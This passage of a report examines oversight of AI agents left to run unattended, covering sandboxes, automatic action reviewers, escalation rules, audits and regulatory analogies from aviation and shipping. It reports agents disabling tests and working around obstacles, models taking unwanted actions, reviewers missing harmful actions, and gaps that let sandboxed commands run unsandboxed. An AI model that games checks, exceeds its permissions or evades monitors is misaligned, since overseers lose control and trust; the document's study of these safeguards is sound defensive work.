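E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p)

V is the value of the work that passes the organisation's checks, C is the money and computing used, L is the loss from failure, and H is the human attention required. E means expected value. The organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν, and it considers only plans that satisfy its mandatory security and reliability rules.

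Bhati wants the formula to stop people from using an expensive engineer for repetitive, easily verified work that an agent could do safely. It is also meant to prevent the opposite error of letting an agent use up millions of tokens and hours of review on work that is hard to verify or could do great damage.

In the migration, the finished work has the same value with or without the limits, and the difference in computing costs is small enough to ignore. The limits reduce the expected loss by $520 and require 50 minutes of attention. If the firm counts each dollar of loss in full (μ = 1), the formula favors the limits unless the firm values an hour of attention at more than $624. If most of the harm falls on other people and the firm sets μ at 0.1, that threshold drops to about $62, and a firm that values attention at $100 an hour would choose the run without limits. The formula therefore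 leads to good choices only if the weights are good, and the mandatory rules have to cover harm that the firm has little reason to count.

Reviewers' attention is also the first resource to run out as a firm adds agents. Ten protected migrations would need more than eight hours of review, all starting at 07:00, so a plan that looks sensible for one task may be impossible for the whole firm.

Bhati proposes the budget for others to test and reports no measurements of it. It would come with a rule to stop a run or call a person when further attempts are no longer worthwhile, but the best rule for stopping is still an open question. Bhati cites a test of very long programming tasks in which agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt, yet no agent setup succeeded more than 30% of the time.

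*Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies a risk budget while the system runs. Before each action with outside effects, the system compares it with a safe default, such as leaving a record unchanged, and charges the added risk to a reserve. If the migration agent had a reserve of $500 a night and each doubtful merger of two customers cost $5, it could make 100 of them and would leave the rest for morning. This tracks potential harm more closely than a cap on the number of actions, but somebody has to set the price of each action. If the risk of a doubtful merger is really $50, the same reserve permits $5,000 of risk.

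### Will people keep the limits on?

Limits get in the way of work, so people loosen them. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, blames this habit in its commentary on PocketOS. The coding tool Cursor prompts the user for approval each time an agent uses an outside service, unless the user has added that service to an allowlist. Users who switch off a protection often go a long time without harm, so the protection comes to seem unnecessary.

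In Claude Code, a standing rule that allows a command such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, can also let the agent rerun that command outside the sandbox without asking. An engineer who adds the rule at 15:00 to avoid interruptions may not realise that it will still apply to an unattended run on the same machine at 03:00.

The objection is strongest against limits that interrupt people constantly. A sandbox that removes 84% of prompts gives its users a reason to keep it on. Defaults matter too, because many people never change them. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, while Claude Code's command sandbox is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, commands run unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start in that case, which is safer for an unattended overnight run.

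Small, temporary exceptions reduce the pressure to remove a limit altogether. Zed's agent can ask for temporary extra access but has to give a reason. It can't ask to write to the folder that holds a project's version history, because it could plant scripts there that run outside the sandbox. In one mode, Claude Code can allow access to an internet address only while a single command runs.

A limit is also more likely to hold if neither the agent nor the person it delays can remove it alone. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from editing the settings that control it. Administrators can prevent a project's files from loosening those settings, and they can lock the list of approved internet addresses. But they can't similarly lock the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer can still add a command to it.

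A limit on the provider's side is harder to remove. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to any program that calls its interface, whatever the customer's engineer has allowed on a laptop. Containers offer less certainty. A firm can give its staff a secure one, but they can still run Claude Code outside it unless the firm controls which software they can install elsewhere. The firm must also ensure the container can reach the databases they need, or they will have a good reason to work around it.

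## Putting review where it can still change the outcome

Even with good limits, some decisions need judgement. In the protected migration, the agent leaves ten irreversible actions until morning, but overnight it also decides which records belong to the same customer, and no spending cap or restricted token can show whether it decided correctly. The engineer has perhaps an hour to review all this. How useful the review is depends on which decisions the engineer sees and whether there is still time to change them.

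Shi and DiFranzo describe a reduced-supervision paradox, in which an agent becomes more useful as people stop inspecting each step, but the firm then relies more heavily on the permissions, records, checks and repairs that replace inspection. Someone still has to verify the agent's work. If the firm has only a detailed log, that job falls to whoever opens it in the morning, when it may be too late to change anything.

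They suggest following one consequential action through seven stages. For the deletion of the old database, the questions would be:

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the agent to delete it, and when does that authority end? |
| Action | Which command deletes it, and what data goes with it? |
| Trace | What record connects the engineer's instruction to the deletion? |
| Checkpoint | What pauses the run before the deletion, and who can refuse? |
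| Validation | Who or what checks the new copy, on what evidence, and does a failed check stop the deletion? |
| Recovery | What can the firm restore, and for how long? |
| Contestation | How can a customer whose record is wrong get someone to investigate? |

A gap at one stage can make the others useless. If there is no backup, even a perfect record of the deletion won't bring the data back. Contestation matters because the customer may be the first to notice that the firm has merged two people's records, but never dealt with the agent and can't see its log. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each consequential action an identifier, so that an affected person can find out who is responsible and ask for a correction.

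They then looked for these controls in 63 public documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks). Records of what the agent did were clear in 37 documents. Checkpoints before a consequential action were clear in six, independent validators in four, ways to recover in two, and a route for complaints in one. Most of the other documents mentioned these controls only vaguely. For example, 38 partly described recovery, often without specifying which effects an operator could undo.

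Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, not at random, and only one person classified them. The audit also covers only what companies and researchers publish. A company may have excellent checkpoints that it doesn't describe, and researchers studying how well an agent uses websites have little reason to discuss refunds. The results therefore don't show how many firms lack these controls, but they do suggest that a buyer who compares agents by reading public documents often won't be able to tell whether review comes in time.

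### Before the irreversible step

A request for approval that appears after a payment comes too late to stop it. Shi and DiFranzo would focus review on changes that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain decisions, and actions that affect people other than the one who gave the instruction. Like Darapaneni and colleagues, they prefer setting rules for each type of action to setting a single level of autonomy.

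Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses similar criteria to decide how closely automated systems should monitor an agent while it works: the stakes of the agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that writes biographies with a fixed set of tools needs much less monitoring than one that transfers money, chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions.

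They also recommend several layers of checks, because no single check will catch every failure. In the migration, a person who reviews the new copy just before the deletion can still save the data, but if the agent made the faulty copy at 23:00, eight hours of work may be wasted. An automatic check after each table would find some faults while they are still quick to fix. The engineer can then concentrate on what the automatic check can't cover.

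The content of a review request matters as much as its timing. If the agent asks only "Shall I proceed?", the engineer has almost nothing to assess. A useful request would include the number of records in each database, a list of the doubtful merges and how long the backup will be kept. A separate program, not the agent, should produce the counts.

### Escalating uncertain decisions

A firm can have the agent pass a decision to a person when the agent is uncertain, instead of fixing every checkpoint in advance. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes a rule based on the firm's past records. The agent escalates if the firm has seen the situation too rarely, if people have responded to it in too many different ways, or if too much money is involved. Merging two customer records with the same name but different addresses might meet all three conditions.

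In simplified notation, the average cost of handling one case is

C = c_A T + (c_H − c_A) E + λM

T is the number of decisions in the case, and E is the number the agent escalates to a person. A decision costs c_A if the agent takes it alone and c_H if it escalates. The agent makes M mistakes in the decisions it takes alone, and each costs λ. A stricter escalation rule raises E and lowers M.

Pal and Bhattacharya tested the rule on a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover about 250,000 cases. Their simulated agent learned from the earlier cases and chose the most common next step in each later one. With a strict rule, it escalated 3.02 decisions per case, and 55.6% of cases had no mistakes. With a looser rule, it escalated 1.90 decisions per case, and 45.2% had no mistakes. Going by their figures, the strict rule avoided about 0.6 mistakes per case for 1.12 extra escalations,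 so it is worth using if a mistake costs at least twice as much as an escalation.

These numbers don't transfer to current agents. The simulated agent was very simple, and Pal and Bhattacharya counted a decision as correct if it matched what the company's staff had done, which may not have been the best choice. A more general result is that most cases can need a person even when the agent escalates only a minority of steps. Under one version of the rule, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone but finish only 49.6% of cases without a person. Under a stricter version, it could take 53.3% of steps alone but finish only 7.1% of cases.

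This matters most at night, when a case that needs a person may have to wait until morning. Much of the difference between the two versions came from 33 common situations. They made up 13.4% of decisions in the later cases, but 69.1% of those cases included at least one. If a firm wrote clear instructions for situations like these, its agents could finish far more cases overnight.

The disruption from escalating at night also depends on what the agent does next. It is large if the agent wakes someone, but small if the agent sets the doubtful merger aside and continues with other customers.

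### Agents that stop to ask

Agents also stop on their own initiative. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude classified the reasons for half a million stops:

| Common reasons Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
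| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only about one in nine stops was a request for approval. An engineer could have settled some of the others before going home, for example by supplying the right credentials. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude may also fail to notice what it doesn't know, since 32% of users' interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections.

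A good question can come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at a set point in the run. When the goal was unclear, agents that got this information a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of one set of tasks. The figure was 50% when they got it three-tenths of the way through and 40% when they never got it. Information about which data to use remained helpful until about halfway.

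A tenth of the way through the migration is 22:00, and three-tenths is midnight. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a run of 1,000 may behave differently. Still, a firm could reasonably have the agent study the database and ask its questions before the engineer leaves. The firm shouldn't count on the agent to ask at the right moment. In a separate test of three models, all now old, two asked their first question about halfway through on average, and the third never asked.

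*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) also found that agents were poor at judging when to ask. They succeeded on 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but on only 4–24% when they had to notice that something was missing and ask a person for it. Anthropic tries to improve this by training Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforcing its choice to pause rather than assume.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether agents ask for permission when they should. Ten models first judged proposed actions, such as permanently deleting a file, and then had to carry out the same tasks with tools. Every model chose to ask the user less often when acting than when judging. One chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The tool tasks hid the proposed action and didn't mention permission, so the experiment doesn't show why the models asked less.

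The three models Pochampally tested did much better with written rules, scoring between 97.3% and 100% when a policy stated which actions needed approval. In the main test, models were about equally likely to act alone whether or not other people would see the result. A firm that wants to approve emails to its customers should therefore put that rule in writing and enforce it in software, because an agent can lose an instruction, as Summer Yue's did.

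Agents may also keep working on tasks they can't finish. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models programming tasks with obstacles, such as a folder they could not change. When an agent needed outside help, it had enough evidence to tell in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third of runs it kept going until it had used up its budget. Some agents also tried things they shouldn't have, such as disabling tests.

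Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, letting them know that not finishing was acceptable. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, although one model rarely used the tool. In an overnight run, such a tool would save money and reduce the time an agent spends looking for ways around an obstacle.

### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer can judge actions at any hour without stopping the work for long. Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model in place of the person who clicks "approve". Operations that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. The model examines riskier operations, including many commands and requests to outside services, before they run.

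The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel.

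By default, the reviewer blocks actions that destroy data or send it outside the firm, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or credentials, or bypass other people's review. It also considers what the user authorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" of a software project doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system brings in the user, or ends the run if there is no way to ask the user.

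The review has two stages. A fast filter allows or flags each action, and the model then reasons at length about the flagged ones. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless ones, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. But adding the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

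Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later results, including a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode did equally well throughout. Separately, Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The share of cases the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

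Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for different work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes auto mode as the built-in default on every plan, so many users now get an automatic reviewer without choosing one.

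*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

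In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that turning the feature on changes only who answers approval requests. It doesn't widen the agent's permissions, so the sandbox still limits what the agent can do without review.

Both systems concentrate on individual actions, but a series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for very long tasks after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. The company then added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were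 minor. The first version was deliberately cautious, so it caused more unnecessary interruptions.

### Can AI check AI?

An AI reviewer is inexpensive and always available. The main objection, from Catalini, Hui and Wu, is that it may share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic's trial gives some evidence of how much a human reviewer would add. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

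The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch. A hurried person is therefore unlikely to catch much of what an AI reviewer misses, but a careful expert may do much better. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas the migration's engineer knows the database. Even the non-programmers in Yan's experiment blocked 60% of the actions that went too far.

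Auto mode can also do much worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

Using a different model is only one way to make a reviewer independent. Shi and DiFranzo also ask what evidence the reviewer receives and whether it can stop the action. A second model that reads only the agent's summary is likely to repeat the agent's mistake. Claude Code's reviewer comes from the same company as the agent, but it sees different evidence and can block the agent's actions.

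Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. There is good evidence that AI review guards against ordinary mistakes better than people who approve requests out of habit, but not that it can replace an expert who takes five minutes over each decision. In the migration, it makes sense for the AI reviewer to handle the routine actions overnight and for the engineer to read the ten irreversible ones in the morning.

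### Who answers the alarm at 03:00?

When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one of the migration's 1,000 actions is harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will raise about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones a night, so about one alarm in 12 is real. The table compares this reviewer with one that has the error rates Anthropic first measured for auto mode.

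| Reviewer | False alarms a night | Real alarms a night | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 10.0 | 0.90 | 11 |
| Auto mode's fast filter alone | 84.9 | 0.93 | 91 |
| Both stages of auto mode | 4.0 | 0.83 | 5 |

The safer the agent is, the less likely each alarm is to be real. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer in the first row still raises ten false alarms a night, but now raises 111 for each real one. An engineer who gets up for most of them will soon stop taking them seriously. Partnership on AI warns that a poorly calibrated monitor can overwhelm its users or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

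The agent can handle many of the alarms itself. In OpenAI's sample, only three actions in 10,000 ended with a question for the user. At that rate, an agent like the one in the migration would ask about one question every three nights, and someone covering 25 such agents would get seven or eight a night. Most of these could wait until morning, since the reviewer has already blocked the action. The firm should wake an engineer only when harm is under way and stopping the agent won't end it, for example when other systems are still copying bad records.

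Whether on-call cover is worth paying for depends on the number of calls. In the earlier example, an hourly check and an on-call engineer cut the average loss per fault from $7,500 to $3,500. If one night in ten has a fault, this saves an average of $400 a night. If the firm pays $200 a night for someone to be available and each call costs another $100, it breaks even at two calls a night. If the reviewer raised ten false alarms a night, the firm would lose money. Sharing one engineer among several agents would spread the $200, but each agent would add calls.

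The engineer also needs enough information to decide whether to stop the agent. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, agents' handover notes almost always identified the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% of the notes only partly described what the agent had already done and checked. An engineer woken at 03:00 would have to reconstruct the missing details from the log, so the firm should have software add a list of completed and unfinished steps to every alert.

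### Audits after the run

Review after a run can shorten the detection delay and show whether the other checks work. OpenAI uses an AI model to read the full record of its internal agents' sessions. According to AINews, the system rates the severity of each session within 30 minutes of its end and alerts security staff to possible problems. That is quick for a ten-minute session, but a fault at 22:00 in the migration could go unreported until 07:30, so the firm would do better to divide the work into shorter sessions.

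People can't read everything an agent does, but they can check a random sample. If an engineer checks ten randomly chosen actions each morning and finds no errors in 300, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of actions contain an error the engineer would recognise. The sample has to be random because one chosen by the agent, or drawn only from customer complaints, could give a very misleading error rate.

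Random audits are much less useful for finding rare harm. With the reviewer in the first row of the table, about one approved action in 9,900 would be harmful. At ten checks a day, the engineer would need about eight years for a 95% chance of finding one. The firm should therefore check every action of the riskiest kinds and a random sample of the rest.

It can also test its reviewers with harmful requests that it has prepared and that can't run, as Anthropic did with its testers. A hundred of these would give a rough estimate of how often a reviewer misses one. They would also give human reviewers feedback that they rarely get in ordinary work.

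## Rules for permitting unattended operation

A firm that audits its agents every morning builds a record of how often they fail. Aviation regulators have used such records since the 1980s to decide how far an aircraft may fly from the nearest suitable airport. Regulators of ships, cars and weapons have found other ways to limit what a machine may do when nobody can quickly correct it.

### Twin-engine airliners on ocean routes

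A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if that engine fails too, the aircraft has to come down wherever it is. The danger of an ocean crossing depends on how long the aircraft would need to reach an airport after losing its first engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, calculates this diversion time at single-engine speed in still air. Without special approval, a twin must stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport. Approval to go further is called ETOPS, originally short for "extended twin-engine operations".

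The permitted distance has grown as engines have improved. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a 1936 rule required landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route of a twin-engine piston airplane. The 60-minute limit came in 1953. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. Longer times are now possible on some remote routes.

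The manufacturer first gets approval for a particular combination of aircraft and engine, and then each airline gets approval for its own operation. Both approvals depend on the in-flight shutdown rate, averaged over the past 12 months. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the limits for aircraft, and *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* sets the limits for airlines.

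| Diversion time | Highest world-fleet rate for aircraft approval (shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours) | Rate in an airline's own fleet that triggers an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with a plan to reach 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Diversions of up to 207 minutes in the North Pacific are an exception and use the 180-minute limits. The strictest limit is about one in-flight shutdown per 100,000 engine hours, or 11 years of continuous running. An airline that exceeds its limit has 30 days to investigate and report. Airlines must also report every unplanned shutdown within 96 hours.

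A short calculation shows why the shutdown rate matters so much. If r is the shutdown rate per engine-hour and t is the diversion time in hours, the chance that one engine shuts down in a given hour and the other follows before the aircraft lands is about

2r²t

provided the engines fail independently. At the 120-minute limits, this is one in 100 million. At the 180-minute limits it is about one in 420 million, and with a 330-minute diversion and a rate of 0.01 it is about one in 900 million. Because r is squared, halving the shutdown rate would allow four times the diversion time at the same risk. The FAA doesn't let airlines use up all of that gain, so the permitted risk is lower on the longest diversions than on the 120-minute ones.

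An aircraft needs more than reliable engines, because some of its other equipment works only for a limited time. If it has permission for a 207-minute diversion, for example, the fire-suppression system in its cargo hold must last at least 222 minutes. The FAA calls its approach "preclude and protect". The airline tries to prevent diversions, but it also makes sure that an aircraft that has to divert will have enough fuel, a usable airport and a way to communicate.

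Airlines have to qualify for the longest diversion times in stages. *Appendix P to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an airline to have 180-minute approval before it can go further. To exceed 240 minutes, it needs two years' experience at 180 minutes or more, including a year at 240. Even then, it must plan to stay within 180 minutes if possible and tell the crew why if it chooses a route that exceeds that limit. An equivalent rule for AI agents would let a firm leave an agent alone all weekend only when the work needed it, even if the agent had qualified to run unattended for that long.

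### When engines share a fault

The calculation above fails if whatever stops the first engine could also stop the second. The FAA therefore restricts maintenance on both engines during the same visit. If an airline can't avoid it, a different technician has to work on each engine, or a second qualified person has to directly supervise the work. Someone must then test the work.

In April 2018 the FAA found a shared fault that better maintenance could not solve. Some blades in certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines vibrated at high thrust and could crack. After one engine shuts down, pilots normally increase thrust on the other, so the first failure would expose the second engine to the same risk of cracking. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) ordered airlines to restrict the affected Boeing 787s. The maximum diversion time fell from 330 to 140 minutes,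 according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018).

The FAA waived the usual public comment period and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. It estimated the cost at $85 for each of 14 US aircraft, which includes an hour's work on the manual but not the cost of flying any longer routes. Regulators can withdraw autonomy this quickly only if they know which machines have the fault and can reach everyone who operates them.

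Some new aircraft don't have to build up a long record before approval. *EASA Certifies A350 XWB for Up To 370 Minute ETOPS* (Van Wagenen, 2014) reports that in October 2014, before the Airbus A350 had carried any paying passengers, European regulators approved it for diversions of up to 370 minutes. The US version of early approval requires evidence from related aircraft, a design that aims for the same shutdown rates, and test flights with diversions of the maximum length. In at least two of these diversions, the same engine must run at its maximum continuous thrust while the other is off.

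The standard route requires experience, and as of September 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations set the minimum at 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. An engine could still pass by luck. One that exactly met the strictest limit would average 2.5 shutdowns in that time, and one with twice the permitted rate would have a 12% chance of two or fewer. The FAA therefore keeps measuring after approval. Under a 2007 section of the Code, the world fleet has to maintain a rate of 0.02 or 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, depending on the diversion time.

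### Engine rooms that are empty at night

On many cargo ships, engineers leave the engine room unattended at night. The *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency, called for monitoring and alarms to keep such ships as safe as was reasonably practicable. The New Zealand Gazette's *Maritime Safety Regulations* (1989) were stricter, requiring such ships to be as safe as those with people in the engine room.

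The engineers are only minutes away, so the rules concentrate on getting one of them to respond. In New Zealand, the alarm had to sound in at least one engineer's cabin, and a second alarm followed if nobody dealt with the fault in time. The US rule, *Additional requirements for periodically unattended machinery plants* in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the deadline by how long an engineer needs to reach the control station from the machinery spaces or the engineers' quarters. A separate alarm for summoning help sounds if nobody acknowledges the main alarm by then, or if the main alarm loses its normal power supply.

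Other requirements give the engineers time to get there. In the US, vital machinery has to switch to a backup automatically, and the ship must restore electrical power within 30 seconds. In New Zealand, the wells that collect water at the bottom of the ship had to be large enough to hold the normal drainage from an entire unattended period. The rules also limited the number of failed automatic attempts to restart the engine, because each attempt uses compressed air that the crew may need later. An agent that keeps retrying a failed command can similarly use up its budget.

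Sometimes the safe response to a fault is to keep going. If the bridge's remote control failed, a New Zealand ship normally had to hold its speed and direction until someone took over in the engine room. A ship that suddenly lost power near rocks would be in more danger than one that kept going. Before leaving an engine room, a US crew must complete and log a checklist showing that the machinery is fit to run unattended. For the database migration, a similar checklist could show that the backup works, the token has the right limits and the on-call engineer's phone is on.

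If a US ship's automation isn't good enough for the crew to leave the engine room empty, someone has to stay on watch. The Code of Federal Regulations then requires an alarm that sounds on the bridge unless that person regularly presses a button. The alarm detects an engineer who has collapsed or fallen asleep, but not one who presses the button without looking at anything.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

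In the US, the pilot of a small drone or an observer must be able to see it throughout the flight under part 107 of the FAA's regulations, unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for flying beyond sight. A delivery company could fly up to 100 drones at once with a permit, but a larger fleet would need a certificate, which takes more scrutiny to obtain. Fleet size matters because one software fault could affect every drone in the air. A rule for AI agents could similarly limit how many copies work unattended at once.

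### Driverless cars that call for help

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver but can ask remote staff for help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

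A response time that is easy to guarantee on an ordinary day can be impossible to meet when every machine has the same problem at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars that each send one question every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can handle these 100 questions an hour. If a power cut makes every car send a question every 15 minutes, 4,000 questions arrive each hour and the company needs 67 people. A failure at a cloud provider could similarly overwhelm a firm with 1,000 AI agents and two engineers on call.

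Remote help also depends on a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Stanford CIS notes that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff who treat each car as a separate case may not be able to clear such a jam, because they might have to move particular cars first.

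Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking at the roadside is a reasonable safe state, but stopping in a junction is not, especially when fire engines need to get through. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

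Waymo's main technical fix is to give the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it partly replaces human confirmation with more autonomy. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and considers them out of date at its current scale. Whether Waymo is right depends on how often the person answering changed what the car did, which Waymo does not report.

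### Weapons that lose contact

The US military has to plan for enemies that deliberately cut its communications. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, for which a person selects the targets. If such a weapon lost contact, it could still engage targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but it was not allowed to choose new ones by itself. Losing contact therefore did not expand what the weapon was permitted to do.

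The directive that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops that sentence from the corresponding passage. Instead, it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further instructions. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new directive still lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure.

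Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A new version needs fresh approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the earlier approval. The directive does not apply to autonomous systems for use in cyberspace, so it does not cover a military AI agent that breaks into computers.

Four kinds of rule recur across these fields, and all of them have a plausible equivalent for AI agents:

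| Rule | Existing example | Possible version for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A good record earns more autonomy | Airlines fly further from an airport as engine shutdowns become rarer | Longer unattended runs after more runs without a serious fault |
| The machine needs a safe state | A ship holds its speed and direction if remote control fails | The agent saves its progress and waits in a copy of the database |
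| Someone must respond in time | An engine-room alarm calls for help if nobody acknowledges it | An alarm calls a second engineer and then pauses the run |
| Permission shrinks when oversight is lost | A weapon that loses contact may not select new targets | An agent that can't reach anyone takes only reversible actions |

### How good a record would an agent need?

An agent's operator can apply the first of these rules only with enough evidence. Suppose an agent completes n runs without a serious failure. If the true chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this 5%, which is about

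3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To show that an agent fails in fewer than one run per 1,000, a firm therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. At one run a night, that takes more than eight years. If one run fails along the way, the total rises to about 4,700.

A firm could run 100 agents and complete 3,000 runs in a month. But this works only if the runs are independent, and copies of the same model share faults. They may all mishandle the same unusual file or stop when the same service goes down. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of agents running each night and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 agents and a correlation of just 0.05, the 3,000 runs count as about 500 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. A month's record is also weak evidence about events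 that happen once a year.

Vendors also replace models often. If a firm runs one job a night and gets a new model every two months, it never has more than about 60 runs with the same one, which is too few to support an upper bound on the failure rate below about 5%. Discarding the whole record at each update would be too strict, since the new model may share a lot with the old one. The FAA lets experience with another aircraft count towards an approval, but a significant part must come from the aircraft in question. A firm could similarly count part of the old model's record and repeat last month's jobs in a sandbox with the new model. This is much easier than with aircraft, because an agent can repeat thousands of jobs without endangering anyone.

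An agent's work also changes, and one that has moved 3,000 small customer databases without trouble may still fail on a hospital's records. A new tool or broader access can matter as much as a new model, because it increases the harm a mistake can do. An airline's approval is similarly limited to a particular combination of aircraft and engine and, for diversions of more than 240 minutes, to named pairs of cities.

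Failures also have to be visible. Everyone on the flight deck knows when an engine has shut down, but an agent can merge two customers' records without anyone noticing. If the firm's checks detect only half of serious failures, it needs about 6,000 apparently clean runs instead of 3,000. Pilots are also on board to handle problems during a diversion, whereas an unattended agent has to handle problems by itself.

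Clean test runs are also weaker evidence if the model recognises tests. Even a record from real work tells us less about an agent with its own aims than about an engine, because an engine doesn't choose when to fail. A record is therefore most useful for judging the risk of ordinary mistakes, and limits on access and spending have to guard against deliberate failures.

### What AI law requires

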